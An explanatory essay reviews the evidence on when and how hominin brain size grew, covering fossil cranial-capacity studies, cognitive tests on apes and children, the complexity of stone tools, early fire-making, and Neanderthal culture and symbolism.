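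He tested the phases by comparing every pair of slices within a stretch of time. If brain size only fluctuates around a fixed value, slices far apart differ no more than slices close together. Under steady growth, the difference increases in proportion to the time between the slices, and under random change it increases with the square root of that time. All four phases differed significantly from random change, but the boundaries between them are unclear. The evidence for the first standstill overlaps with the evidence for the first growth phase between 2.3 and 1.7 million years ago.

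Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, found a similar starting date by a different method. He fitted a line to 193 skulls, using the data to determine where it should bend, and found bends about 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago. The second bend matches nothing in Gingerich's series, and Weber's line does not bend 700,000 years ago, when Gingerich's second growth phase begins. Diniz Filho (2019) cites older work that found a pause in brain growth relative to body size between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago, which roughly fits Gingerich's second standstill.

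The best-supported date for the start of growth is near 2 million years ago, though not everyone accepts it. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) puts the upturn at the appearance of *Homo*, about 2.5 million years ago. Few skulls survive from that period. Five of Gingerich's 33 time slices contain no skull, and at least two of these fall between 2.9 and 2.6 million years ago.

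Whether growth looks gradual also depends on the length of the time slices. With slices of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random change. With slices of 200,000 years, the growth phases looked directional again, but now the standstills looked random. A single straight line through all 233 skulls shows only steady growth. Weber makes a similar point about computing, which advanced in many small steps over the past century but would probably look like one giant leap to an archaeologist 40,000 years from now.

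### How fast they grew

Gingerich measured how fast brain size changed in standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation is about 10% of brain volume, the usual spread among living people. He estimated that average brain size typically rose or fell by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is about 1.5%, or 20 ml in a modern brain. This rate is almost exactly the median of 814 rates that biologists have measured in living populations of many kinds.

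If all those steps had been upwards, the whole increase of the past 3.2 million years would have taken only about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. It took more than 120,000 generations, so nearly all the steps must have cancelled out. The long-term rate was more than a thousand times slower than the generation-to-generation rate.

The figure of 0.15 is uncertain. Nobody has measured braincases across successive generations of any hominin, so Gingerich had to extrapolate from much longer intervals. His series also averages fewer than three skulls per date, so some of the difference between dates is probably ordinary variation among individuals. But a lower figure would still be more than enough to allow for slow growth, because the long-term rate is so small.

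Several studies find that growth sped up over time. Miller and colleagues compared four models of how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for their bodies. They scored the models with AICc, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity; lower scores are better. Growth that was both directional and accelerating scored −23.4, acceleration without a preferred direction −21.9, steady directional growth −17.6 and undirected drift −14.6. The evidence for acceleration is fairly good, but the top two scores are too close to show whether the growth was also directional. The analysis also used only nine species averages, and a model of smooth acceleration would fit quite well even if brains had stayed the same size for a million years and then started to grow.

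### How extinction could create the trend

Extinction produced the gap in brain size between living apes and living people, and it could in principle have produced much of the upward trend as well. Even if species never changed once they had formed, and a new species was as likely to have a smaller brain than its parent species as a larger one, the average brain size of the whole group would rise if small-brained species died out sooner.

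In *Punctuated equilibria* (1977), Gould and his fellow palaeontologist Niles Eldredge presented human evolution as a particularly good example of this process. They said nobody had detected gradual change within any hominin species, and attributed the trend to the "differential success of essentially static taxa". If they were right, survivorship bias would affect the trend in the fossils as well as the comparison between living species.

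Extinction can raise a group's average braincase size, but it cannot turn a group whose largest braincase is 560 ml into one with braincases of 1,400 ml. According to Gould and Eldredge, larger brains appeared when new species formed, in episodes that look instantaneous in the fossil record but lasted many generations.

Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), measured how much each process contributed. They divided the skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago into periods of 300,000 years and split the change between one period and the next into three parts:

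$$\bar{x}_2-\bar{x}_1=(\bar{s}_2-\bar{s}_1)+(\bar{x}_2-\bar{s}_2)+(\bar{s}_1-\bar{x}_1)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average for all hominins in a period and $\bar{s}$ is the average for only the lineages present in both periods. The first part is growth within surviving lineages, the second is the effect of newly arrived species, and the third is the effect of species that disappeared.

For example, suppose the first period has two species, with braincases of 450 and 600 ml. By the second period, the smaller-brained species has died out, the other's braincase has grown to 660 ml, and a new species with a 900 ml braincase has appeared. The average rises by 255 ml, from 525 to 780 ml. Growth within the surviving lineage accounts for 60 ml, the new species for 120 ml and the extinction for 75 ml.

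In the real data, growth within lineages accounted for most of the increase in brain size, with a share of 88% when Du and colleagues sorted the skulls into fewer species and 64% when they sorted them into more. The appearance of larger-brained species and the disappearance of smaller-brained ones together accounted for the remaining 12% to 36%, so extinction alone explains less than that.

The arrival and disappearance of species affected average brain size most at particular times. Larger-brained species of *Homo* appeared around 2 million years ago, about when the small-brained hominins of southern Africa disappear from this set of skulls. The eastern African *Paranthropus* disappears about 1.4 million years ago. Almost every arrival and disappearance raised the average, and species with smaller brains tended to last less long. The correlation between brain size and how long a species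 lasted is moderate (0.41) and may be indirect. For example, small-brained species may have died out sooner because they occupied smaller areas. The dates will also shift as people find more skulls.

Du and colleagues then compared the growth within lineages with what natural selection could achieve. If selection has strength $\beta$ and the trait responds to it with readiness $e$, the trait changes over $t$ generations by a factor of

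$$(1+e\beta)^t$$

Du and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.28, a typical value from studies of other species, and $e$ to 0.00006, an estimate from living people. With these values, brain volume should increase by a factor of 1.2 over 11,110 generations, or 300,000 years. Observed growth was slower than this in every period except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. At the predicted rate, brains would have grown more than sixfold in 3 million years, but they only about tripled. The researchers suggest that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of standstill or random drift too short to show up in the fossil record.

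### Growth within species

A newer study, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), attributes even more of the growth to change within species. The researchers collected 285 cranial capacities from the whole hominin record. Because the family tree, the skulls' dates and the species of some skulls are uncertain, they drew 1,000 plausible family trees and made 1,000 versions of the dataset. Each version gave every skull a random date within its possible range and assigned each disputed skull to one of the species that specialists had proposed for it. They counted an effect as real only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of the 1,000 runs.

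Their model separates change within species from change between species by splitting each skull's date into two numbers. One is the average date for its species, and the other is how much earlier or later the skull is than that average. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log V=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar{t}+\beta_2(t-\bar{t})+\beta_3\bar{m}+\beta_4(m-\bar{m})+\text{shared ancestry}$$

where $V$ is the volume of a skull, $t$ its date, $m$ the animal's body mass, and $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{m}$ the averages for its species. If brains grew within species, $\beta_2$ should show that later skulls of a species are larger than earlier ones. If later species simply had larger brains than earlier species, the effect should appear in $\beta_1$.

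Time had a significant effect only within species. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members, but a species' average date did not help to predict its brain size once the model included body mass and ancestry. The number of times a lineage had split made no difference either. Heavier species had larger brains, but heavier individuals within a species did not. Püschel and colleagues think that brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and that increases in body mass as new species formed preserved those gains.

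They also found that growth within species was faster in later species. It was slow in *A. africanus* and fastest in Neanderthals, and the correlation between a species' date and its rate of growth was 0.74, or 0.9 without Neanderthals. This is stronger evidence of acceleration than Miller and colleagues' nine averages, though the two studies use many of the same fossils.

In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) argue more generally that broad patterns can emerge from changes within species. They studied the relationship between brain and body size in 4,679 animal species. All three were also on Püschel's team, so their paper extends the group's idea but doesn't independently confirm it.

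Püschel and colleagues conclude that change within species seems to explain the growth in relative brain size entirely. That is probably too strong, because the test for differences between species has only as many data points as there are species and could easily miss a real effect. Another weakness is that body masses were missing for 184 of the 285 skulls, so the team gave them random values from the range for their species, which cannot reveal a link between brain size and body mass within a species. However, living primates show little such link, and the team got the same results when it filled in the missing masses differently.

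The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Du and colleagues analysed brain volume itself, whereas Püschel and colleagues analysed brain volume relative to body mass. If bodies grew larger as new species formed, some of the increase in brain volume would have occurred between species, even though all the increase relative to body mass occurred within them.

### The case for bursts at the origin of species

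Tattersall and colleagues instead argue from the same record that most increases in brain size came with the arrival of a new species, and that clear trends within a species are rare. They see no consistent growth in eastern Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Three skulls from about 1.6 million years ago held 804, 848 and 900 ml. One from 1.4 to 1.2 million years ago held 1,067 ml, two from about 1 million years ago held 995 ml each, and one from 900,000 years ago held only 700–800 ml. Much of the case for a standstill depends on that last skull, which Du and colleagues list as especially incomplete or distorted.

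Their deeper objection follows from their preference for recognising many species. If they are right to do so, some of the apparent growth in brain size within species is really one species replacing another.

The skulls of *H. erectus* from Java show how much estimates of brain growth within a species depend on which skulls are assigned to it. The average brain volume was 917 ml at Sangiran more than a million years ago, 986 ml at Sambungmacan perhaps 500,000 years ago, and 1,148 ml at Ngandong about 110,000 years ago. If all of these skulls belong to one species, its average brain volume grew by 231 ml. But Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the Ngandong skulls belong to a separate, closely related species. In that case, only 69 ml, or 30% of the increase, occurred within *H. erectus*, and the other 162 ml is the difference between the two species.

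Du and colleagues' own results support this, since the share of growth within lineages fell from 88% to 64% when they recognised more species. Dividing the fossils into still more species would probably lower it further. Püschel and colleagues tried several other classifications and got much the same result each time, but those classifications mostly used species that other researchers had already named.

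Fossil dates are too imprecise to rule out bursts of brain growth. The average *H. heidelbergensis* brain was 268 ml larger than the average Asian *H. erectus* brain, a difference of about 2.5 of Gingerich's standard deviations. Even at a hundredth of his generation-to-generation rate, brains would have grown that much in about 40,000 years. Dates for skulls of this age are typically uncertain by more than that, so the growth would look like a sudden jump.

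Tattersall and colleagues accept that brains grew over the long run, and they think this happened separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia. A single lucky mutation in our own ancestors is a poor explanation for large brains, because Neanderthal brains reached a similar size largely independently.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, review this dispute and side with growth within lineages. They accept that unequal survival could have created the trend, but think that the studies by Du, Püschel and their colleagues make this unlikely as the main explanation. They add that both processes could have occurred, since a pressure that favoured larger brains could have enlarged the brains of some species while eliminating others that responded less well. Ben-Dor and Barkai have an interest in the answer because their own theory involves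 a long-lasting pressure on hominins, the decline in the size of their prey. But their reading fits the evidence better than Gould and Eldredge's view that species are static.

They find it unusual that the growth lasted so long. They cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements, from many kinds of organism, in which directional change was the best description of only 5%, or 13% with more sensitive methods. One possible reason for these low figures is that directional change usually lasts less than about 10,000 years, which is too short to show up in most rocks. Gingerich's two phases of brain growth lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years.

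### Small brains that lasted

*H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* had small brains at a time when other hominins had far larger ones, so they do not fit a simple progression from small brains to large. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about as old as *H. naledi*, had cranial capacities of 1,375 and 1,467 ml. *H. floresiensis* lived at the same time as Neanderthals, whose brains were more than three times as large.

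Researchers disagree about how the two species came to have such small brains. Tattersall and colleagues think both most likely kept the small brains of their ancestors. Weber attributes the size of *H. floresiensis* to island dwarfing, the tendency of large animals to become smaller on islands. If he is right, its brain probably shrank along with its body, which would mean that increases in brain size could be reversed. On either view, these lineages evolved for hundreds of thousands more years without developing large brains.

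*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026) lists *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* as exceptions to the general trend, and other studies often leave them out. Gingerich plotted them on his graph but excluded them from the calculations, as he did with *Paranthropus*, because he wanted to follow the broad lineage that led to modern humans. That aim is reasonable, but it means selecting fossils by their resemblance to the eventual survivors. His four phases therefore describe one successful line and are little guide to what usually happened to hominin brains. Weber also left out the two species, but his results hardly changed when he put them back, because so few skulls have little effect on an average.

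### What braincase volume leaves out

Brain volume is only a weak guide to mental ability. Miller and colleagues do cite evidence that, across living primates, total brain volume predicts cognitive ability better than measures that correct for body size. But that evidence comes from comparing very different species, such as lemurs and apes, so it is much less useful for comparing two hominins with brains of similar size. Neanderthals had slightly smaller brains on average than Ice Age *H. sapiens*, although ten of the later Neanderthals averaged 1,567 ml, slightly more than the *H. sapiens* average. These figures can't show which of the two could plan further ahead.

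A braincase preserves the brain's size and outer shape, but not the number of neurons or the connections between them. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) argues that studies of the evolution of thought must consider the brain's organisation as well as its volume. Even in living people, the sizes of the brain's parts reveal less than many researchers have assumed. Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is very large for our body size but no larger than expected for a primate with so large a brain overall. This finding challenges the idea that humans owe their abilities to an unusually large neocortex.

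The volumes can also be uncertain. Researchers measured one *H. erectus* skull from Ngawi on Java at 870 ml by water displacement, while others measured it at 959 ml using a scan. This 89 ml gap is more than twice the difference between the average chimpanzee and the average *A. afarensis*.

Although technology has advanced since the Ice Age, the brains of *H. sapiens* have shrunk by about a tenth. Specialists dispute when this happened. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue than the older, more intuitive way of thinking, but researchers cannot test that idea with fossils.

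## What tools, fire and symbols show about extinct minds

Psychologists can test only living species, and a braincase cannot show what a hominin could do. Evidence about minds between those of apes and humans therefore has to come from what extinct hominins made, burned and carried.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden food as it moved, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding or producing gestures, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

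| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations of the ape–human gap. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, children too young for school should lead only on the social tasks. The children and apes tied on the physical tasks, which clearly favours the second explanation.

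Results varied widely between tasks, though. Chimpanzees were better than children at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%), while children were better at finding food from the noise it made (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues concede that the special human skill might therefore be an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The social average also depends heavily on a single task, social learning, which counts for a third of it but consists of just three trials in which someone demonstrated a solution. Those trials produce about two-thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees in the social average. Without them, the difference would shrink from 38 points to 20.

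In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that this study and eight others like it compared groups that differed in much more than species. The children had spent their lives among adults who point at things, while the apes were between 3 and 21 years old, lived in sanctuaries or similar institutions, and took the tests in cages. In an older experiment, children and apes had to follow a pointing hand to find hidden objects. The apes did worse on average, but the two raised by people did about as well as the children. Another team placed toys less than 2 metres from infants and food 6 metres from apes, and concluded that only human infants gesture from a distance. When Leavens and others put food at roughly the infants' distance, about half of 166 chimpanzees gestured without moving closer, as about half of the infants had.

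These objections affect the social results more than the physical ones. The chimpanzees did the physical tasks in the same cages and at the same ages, yet they matched the children. Whatever held them back must have affected the social tasks in particular, as a lack of practice with human gestures easily could. Some of the 38 points probably reflect upbringing, but nobody knows how many.

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four parrot species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes the same comparison for ravens. So the battery separates toddlers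 from other animals but hardly separates chimpanzees from monkeys with much smaller brains. A living *H. habilis* might therefore score like a chimpanzee on these tasks even if it had other abilities that chimpanzees lack.

### A difference in kind

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to call the mental difference between humans and other animals one of degree. They accept that animals learn a great deal about what they can perceive, but argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations, as when a child sees that a nest is to a bird what a kennel is to a dog.

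Their argument depends on showing that animals can pass clever-looking tests by simpler means. In one such test, the animal sees a sample and must choose the display that matches it in sameness or difference. After AA, the right choice is BB rather than CD. After EF, it is GH rather than JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed versions of this. But an animal could succeed with no idea of "same" if it merely judged how varied each display looked. One measure of variety is entropy, which for a display of $n$ different icons is

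$$H=\log_2 n$$

and for a display of identical icons is zero. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, and two different icons have only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore start to fail on "different" when the displays shrink, and should have no trouble with "same". Two baboons did just that when experimenters cut the sample from 16 icons to 2. The change made no significant difference to two human adults.

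Some critics thought the conclusion came too early. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might do better if they had the same experiences. Later work has also weakened one part of Penn and colleagues' claim, that only humans understand mental states. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in advance at the place where a person wrongly believed an object was.

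Even if Penn and colleagues are right about every living animal, the human ability may have evolved in several steps, and it may have first appeared in a species other than *H. sapiens*. Feathers, for example, separate pigeons from crocodiles, but some extinct dinosaurs also had them. Tests on living species can show that one has an ability and another lacks it, but not how many stages the ability took to evolve.

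Penn and colleagues seem to accept this. They limit their claim to "extant" minds and write that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. In *Darwin's triumph* (2008), a reply to their critics, they place themselves closer to Darwin than many of their contemporaries are. Suddendorf answered them in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) with his argument from extinction, and added that reducing the difference to one trait was premature.

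The main disagreement is over how many traits set the human mind apart, and archaeology offers some evidence. If a single new capacity made the human mind, signs of planning, teaching and symbolism might be expected to appear at about the same time. If there were several, such as Suddendorf's open-ended imagination and drive to link minds, extinct species could have had some without the others, and the signs should be spread out. But spread-out signs would not rule out a single capacity, because it might also take a long time to show in what people make.

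### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools provide the longest record of behaviour. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated the tools were to make by counting the procedures involved. Paige told Scientific American that these are like the steps in a recipe. A sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three. Their paper *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* lists 33 possible procedures and records which of them each of 155 technologies used. Most of the entries come from 100 archaeological sites.

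Paige and Perreault looked for the start of cumulative culture, which means knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. As a baseline for what individuals can do without it, they used the tools of living primates, the first attempts of untrained people and flakes struck at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago took 1 to 6 steps to make, which is within the baseline. From then until 600,000 years ago they took 4 to 7 steps, and after that 5 to 18. The maximum rose by one step in the first 2.7 million years and by eleven in the next 600,000. Brains had already grown a good deal by 600,000 years ago, so larger brains did not bring more complicated tools straight away.

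The weakest part of the method is its baseline of untrained volunteers, who have about twice the brain volume of *H. habilis* and have used knives since childhood. *H. habilis* may have had to learn from others how to make tools that these volunteers can work out alone. Cumulative culture could therefore be older than 600,000 years, which Paige and Perreault give as a minimum.

However, there is little reason to assume that the makers of the very oldest tools were taught. Tennie and colleagues, in *Resetting the null hypothesis*, propose that early toolmakers might each have been able to find the technique for themselves. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* defends the same view of the basic flaking methods. Sharp flakes can even form by accident. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that capuchin monkeys in Brazil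 leave them behind when cracking nuts.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for a gap in the dates of early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge of toolmaking, and found none. They take this as a sign that hominins passed the knowledge down without a break. But the record would look equally continuous if individuals had kept rediscovering the technique, so this result doesn't show which happened.

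Archaeologists often can't tell which species made a tool. In *All the hominins made tools*, Hawks considers ten sites. Only five have any hominin fossils, and only one has fossils that anyone can assign to a species, *Paranthropus robustus*.

Other measures of technology also follow a different timeline. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that the length of cutting edge toolmakers got from each kilogram of stone rose sharply well before the last 100,000 years and then levelled off. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago and carefully planned cores for striking large flakes to about 900,000. The late rise is therefore in the number of steps in stoneworking, a measure that may miss other kinds of progress, particularly in wood and fibre, which rot.

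There is some direct evidence that later toolmaking built on earlier toolmaking. In *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*, researchers recorded the movements of people making copies of simple tools from about 2.5 million years ago and hand axes from about 500,000 years ago. Both tasks used the same basic actions, but the hand axes needed more complex sequences. The rules for making the simple tools were a subset of the rules for making the hand axes.

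The implications for language are much less clear. Herrmann and colleagues guess that *H. erectus* still lacked the crucial social skills 1 to 2 million years ago, citing its rapid, chimpanzee-like brain growth in childhood and the scarcity of cultural differences between groups. Key thinks that even early hand axes may have been so hard to learn to make that their makers needed language, and raises the possibility that a talking *H. erectus* lived beside a *Paranthropus* that could not talk. He also notes that the date of 600,000 years suggests a later origin for complex language than the anatomy does. He bases part of his case on experiments in which spoken teaching helped people learn toolmaking. But those learners were *H. sapiens*, and a species without speech may have taught in some other way.

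In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) judged what kind of teaching would have sustained each of 103 practices that appeared during the Stone Age, based on how close the learner had to be to the teacher, how often lessons had to be repeated and who taught whom. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged mainly between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. The first date agrees with Paige and Perreault's, though both studies rely on much the same archaeological evidence. Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that the judgements of difficulty come from modern archaeologists, who did not grow up knapping flint.

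### Making fire

Keeping a natural fire alive is easier than starting one. Key considers fire use possible from 1.5 million to 1 million years ago and certain by 780,000 years ago. Until recently, the oldest good evidence that anyone could start a fire came from Neanderthal sites in northern France about 50,000 years old.

PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025) describes much older evidence from Barnham in eastern England. A team led by the British Museum found a patch of baked clay, hand axes cracked by intense heat, and two fragments of iron pyrite, all about 400,000 years old. Pyrite sparks when it hits flint. According to Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, people lit fires there several times.

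Repeated burning in one spot is hard to explain by wildfires. The claim that people started the fires is less secure, because it depends on two pieces of pyrite that Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, describes as two centimetres in size. The excavators argue that pyrite is rare in the area, so somebody must have brought it, which is a good case for so little material. Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, says only that the site "may be" the earliest.

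The excavators attribute the fires to early Neanderthals because of fossils from elsewhere in Europe. Even if that is wrong, the fire-makers are very unlikely to have been *H. sapiens*, whose oldest known fossils are African and little more than 300,000 years old. Carrying pyrite to a camp takes some foresight, because the person carrying it expects to need a fire later, but two fragments aren't enough to tell how far ahead that person was planning.

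Barnham also shows how little a missing record can prove. There is no comparably good evidence of fire-making from the roughly 350,000 years between those fires and the French ones. Either people lost the skill and rediscovered it, or they had it for much of that time and archaeologists have not found the traces. Before the Barnham discovery, someone could have used the same lack of evidence to argue that nobody made fire before 50,000 years ago.

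### Glue, stalagmites and disputed symbols

Nature Asia (2025) suggests that fire-making may have helped people make glue for fixing stone blades to handles. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* treats such tools as strong evidence of inherited know-how. The maker has to prepare several parts before joining them, and using the adhesive is very hard to learn just by watching.

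Neanderthals were making tar from birch bark by about 200,000 years ago. Archaeologists once thought that this required careful control of heat and air. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues found a much easier method, in which tar collects on a stone beside burning bark and can be scraped off. Tar alone is therefore weak evidence of sophisticated skill. In 2023 Schmidt's team compared two lumps of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany with tar made by various methods, and concluded that the Neanderthals had heated the bark underground with little oxygen. If the team is right, Neanderthals had improved on the easy method, presumably over generations. The sample is only two lumps, but this is among the better evidence for cumulative culture in an extinct species.

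Neanderthals could also build. In Bruniquel Cave in south-western France, someone broke off about 400 pieces of stalagmite and arranged them in rings, more than 300 metres from the entrance. The mineral that later grew over the pieces dates the work to about 176,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were the only people known in the region. The age and the human origin are fairly secure. The builders must have had artificial light, and they probably worked together. The purpose of the rings is unknown.

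The evidence that Neanderthals used symbols is weaker. Eagle talons from Krapina in Croatia, about 130,000 years old, have cut marks and may have formed a necklace. In 2018 researchers dated the mineral crust over paintings in three Spanish caves to more than 64,000 years ago, long before the first known *H. sapiens* in Spain. Critics replied that water can wash uranium out of such crusts, which makes them appear too old. They also questioned whether people had made all the marks.

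Even if all these claims failed, Neanderthals could still have been capable of symbolic thought. Colagè and d'Errico discuss research by Stibbard-Hawkes on present-day African foragers, who have fully modern minds but may leave few lasting signs of symbolism because they move often and use perishable materials. Early *H. sapiens* also left very few symbols. Artefacts show only the minimum their makers could do, and their abilities may have been much greater.

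### Did *Homo naledi* bury its dead?

In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues announced that the small-brained *H. naledi* had dug graves in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa and engraved the walls. If true, this claim would upset the usual picture of extinct minds more than any other. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence inadequate. Critics thought that the bodies could have reached the chambers in other ways and that natural movement of the sediment could have covered them. The team published a fuller case in 2025, but it did not end the dispute. Key's review of October 2026 still associates no material culture with *H. naledi*.

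The burials are best treated as unproven. If they are real, a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's was enough for an activity otherwise known only from large-brained species. That would make it harder to justify inferring ability from brain volume. The burials would be weaker evidence about beliefs, since there are practical reasons to put a corpse out of reach.

### A late revolution or a gradual assembly

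The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that fully modern behaviour began suddenly, about 50,000 years ago, and that a genetic change in the brain probably caused it. Art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools became much more common around then. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied that this "revolution" was largely an illusion created by too much attention to Europe. They argued that the separate parts of modern behaviour had appeared in Africa at different times and places over about 250,000 years or more.

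The table lists some early dates, mostly from Key's review.

| Evidence | Years ago | Probable makers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flaked stone | 3.3 million | *Kenyanthropus* or *Australopithecus* |
| Hand axes | 1.75 million | *H. erectus* |
| Regular production of bone tools | 1.5 million | probably *H. erectus* |
| Secure evidence of fire use | 780,000 | uncertain |
| Spears, digging sticks and wooden structures | at least 400,000 | later large-brained *Homo* |
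| Fire-making | 400,000 | early Neanderthals |
| Fine stone points of the Still Bay type | 77,000–70,000 | *H. sapiens* |

These dates support McBrearty and Brooks, and suggest that the assembly began well before *H. sapiens*. Key describes the transitions between species and between technologies as gradual and overlapping. The developments in the table appeared over more than a million years, so several smaller changes are more likely to explain them than one new capacity.

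Klein's view does have one good piece of support. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel that tested whether old symbolic objects seem rare only because most have decayed. They concluded that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real.

A genetic mutation probably did not cause the increase. By the time of Klein's revolution, the ancestors of some living peoples had already been diverging for perhaps 250,000 years. All living peoples have the capacity for art and language, so a crucial mutation that late would have had to spread to every population through interbreeding. Practices can spread much faster than genes. Larger populations, more contact between groups or better teaching could all have produced the increase with the brains people already had.

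### The two parts of the gap

The archaeological record divides the ape–human gap into two parts. The first runs from the abilities of the last common ancestor, for which chimpanzees are an imperfect substitute, to those of early *H. sapiens* foragers. Extinct species fill much of this part, though unevenly, with flaked stone, then hand axes, fire, glue and buildings. The number of steps needed to make tools rose after 600,000 years ago, which may be a real acceleration, but one hardly unique to *H. sapiens*. Genetic estimates place our line's split from that of Neanderthals and Denisovans at around the same time, so cumulative culture may have begun before the split. Comparing only chimpanzees and living people would wrongly attribute it to *H. sapiens* alone.

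The second part of the gap, from those foragers to farming, cities and science, opened entirely within *H. sapiens*, so the extinction of other species can't explain it. If Neanderthals were still alive, they would fall near the early foragers, and this part of the gap would be just as wide. It also opened very recently. Farming has existed for about 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and modern science for less than 0.01%.

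Human brains did not grow during this second stage. Living foragers belong to the same species as engineers and have the same capacities, and their children can become engineers if they get the training. The two groups differ in the knowledge available to them.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a human mind comes from that store. Penn and colleagues quote Tomasello and Rakoczy, who supposed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues think the difference goes much deeper than culture or language. The experiment would be unethical, and the untrained modern toolmakers in Paige and Perreault's baseline are a distant substitute. Without instruction, they did not get very far at stoneworking. The baseline they helped to set reaches only about 6 steps, compared with 18 for the most complicated ancient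 tools.

A simple model shows how a modest difference in learning could lead to a huge difference in knowledge. Let each generation invent $a$ new techniques and pass on a fraction $r$ of those it already has. The stock of techniques, $K$, then changes from one generation to the next by

$$K_{t+1}=rK_t+a$$

and eventually settles at $a/(1-r)$. If each generation passes on 90% of what it has, the stock levels off at 10 times what one generation invents. At 99% it levels off at 100 times, and at 99.9% at 1,000 times. Nobody in the model has become more inventive. This is a threshold effect, a large change in results caused by a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity. Social learning, the skill in which toddlers most exceeded chimpanzees, is one that would raise $r$. So would larger groups and writing, neither of which needs a change in the brain.

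Real knowledge is harder to count than this. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, which begins to rise with the scientific revolution, but argues that a rise in discoveries does not by itself show that technology is becoming more complex. The model also leaves out that existing inventions make new ones easier, which would speed up the later stages.

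Even so, the model explains why tools can be a poor guide to their makers' minds. If each generation lasts 25 years and passes on 99.9% of its stock of tools, a group that starts with nothing needs about 57,000 years to reach nine-tenths of its final stock. Its first members would have almost none of the tools its last members had, even though their brains were the same.

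## Why the other human species disappeared

Neanderthals could probably make fire, and they built rings of broken stalagmites deep inside a cave, but they died out about 40,000 years ago. The Denisovans and *H. floresiensis* are also extinct. If chance decided which species survived, the gap between apes and humans is largely an accident. If *H. sapiens* displaced the others, the gap exists partly because our species had an advantage over them, and our nearest relatives are missing because they were so similar to us.

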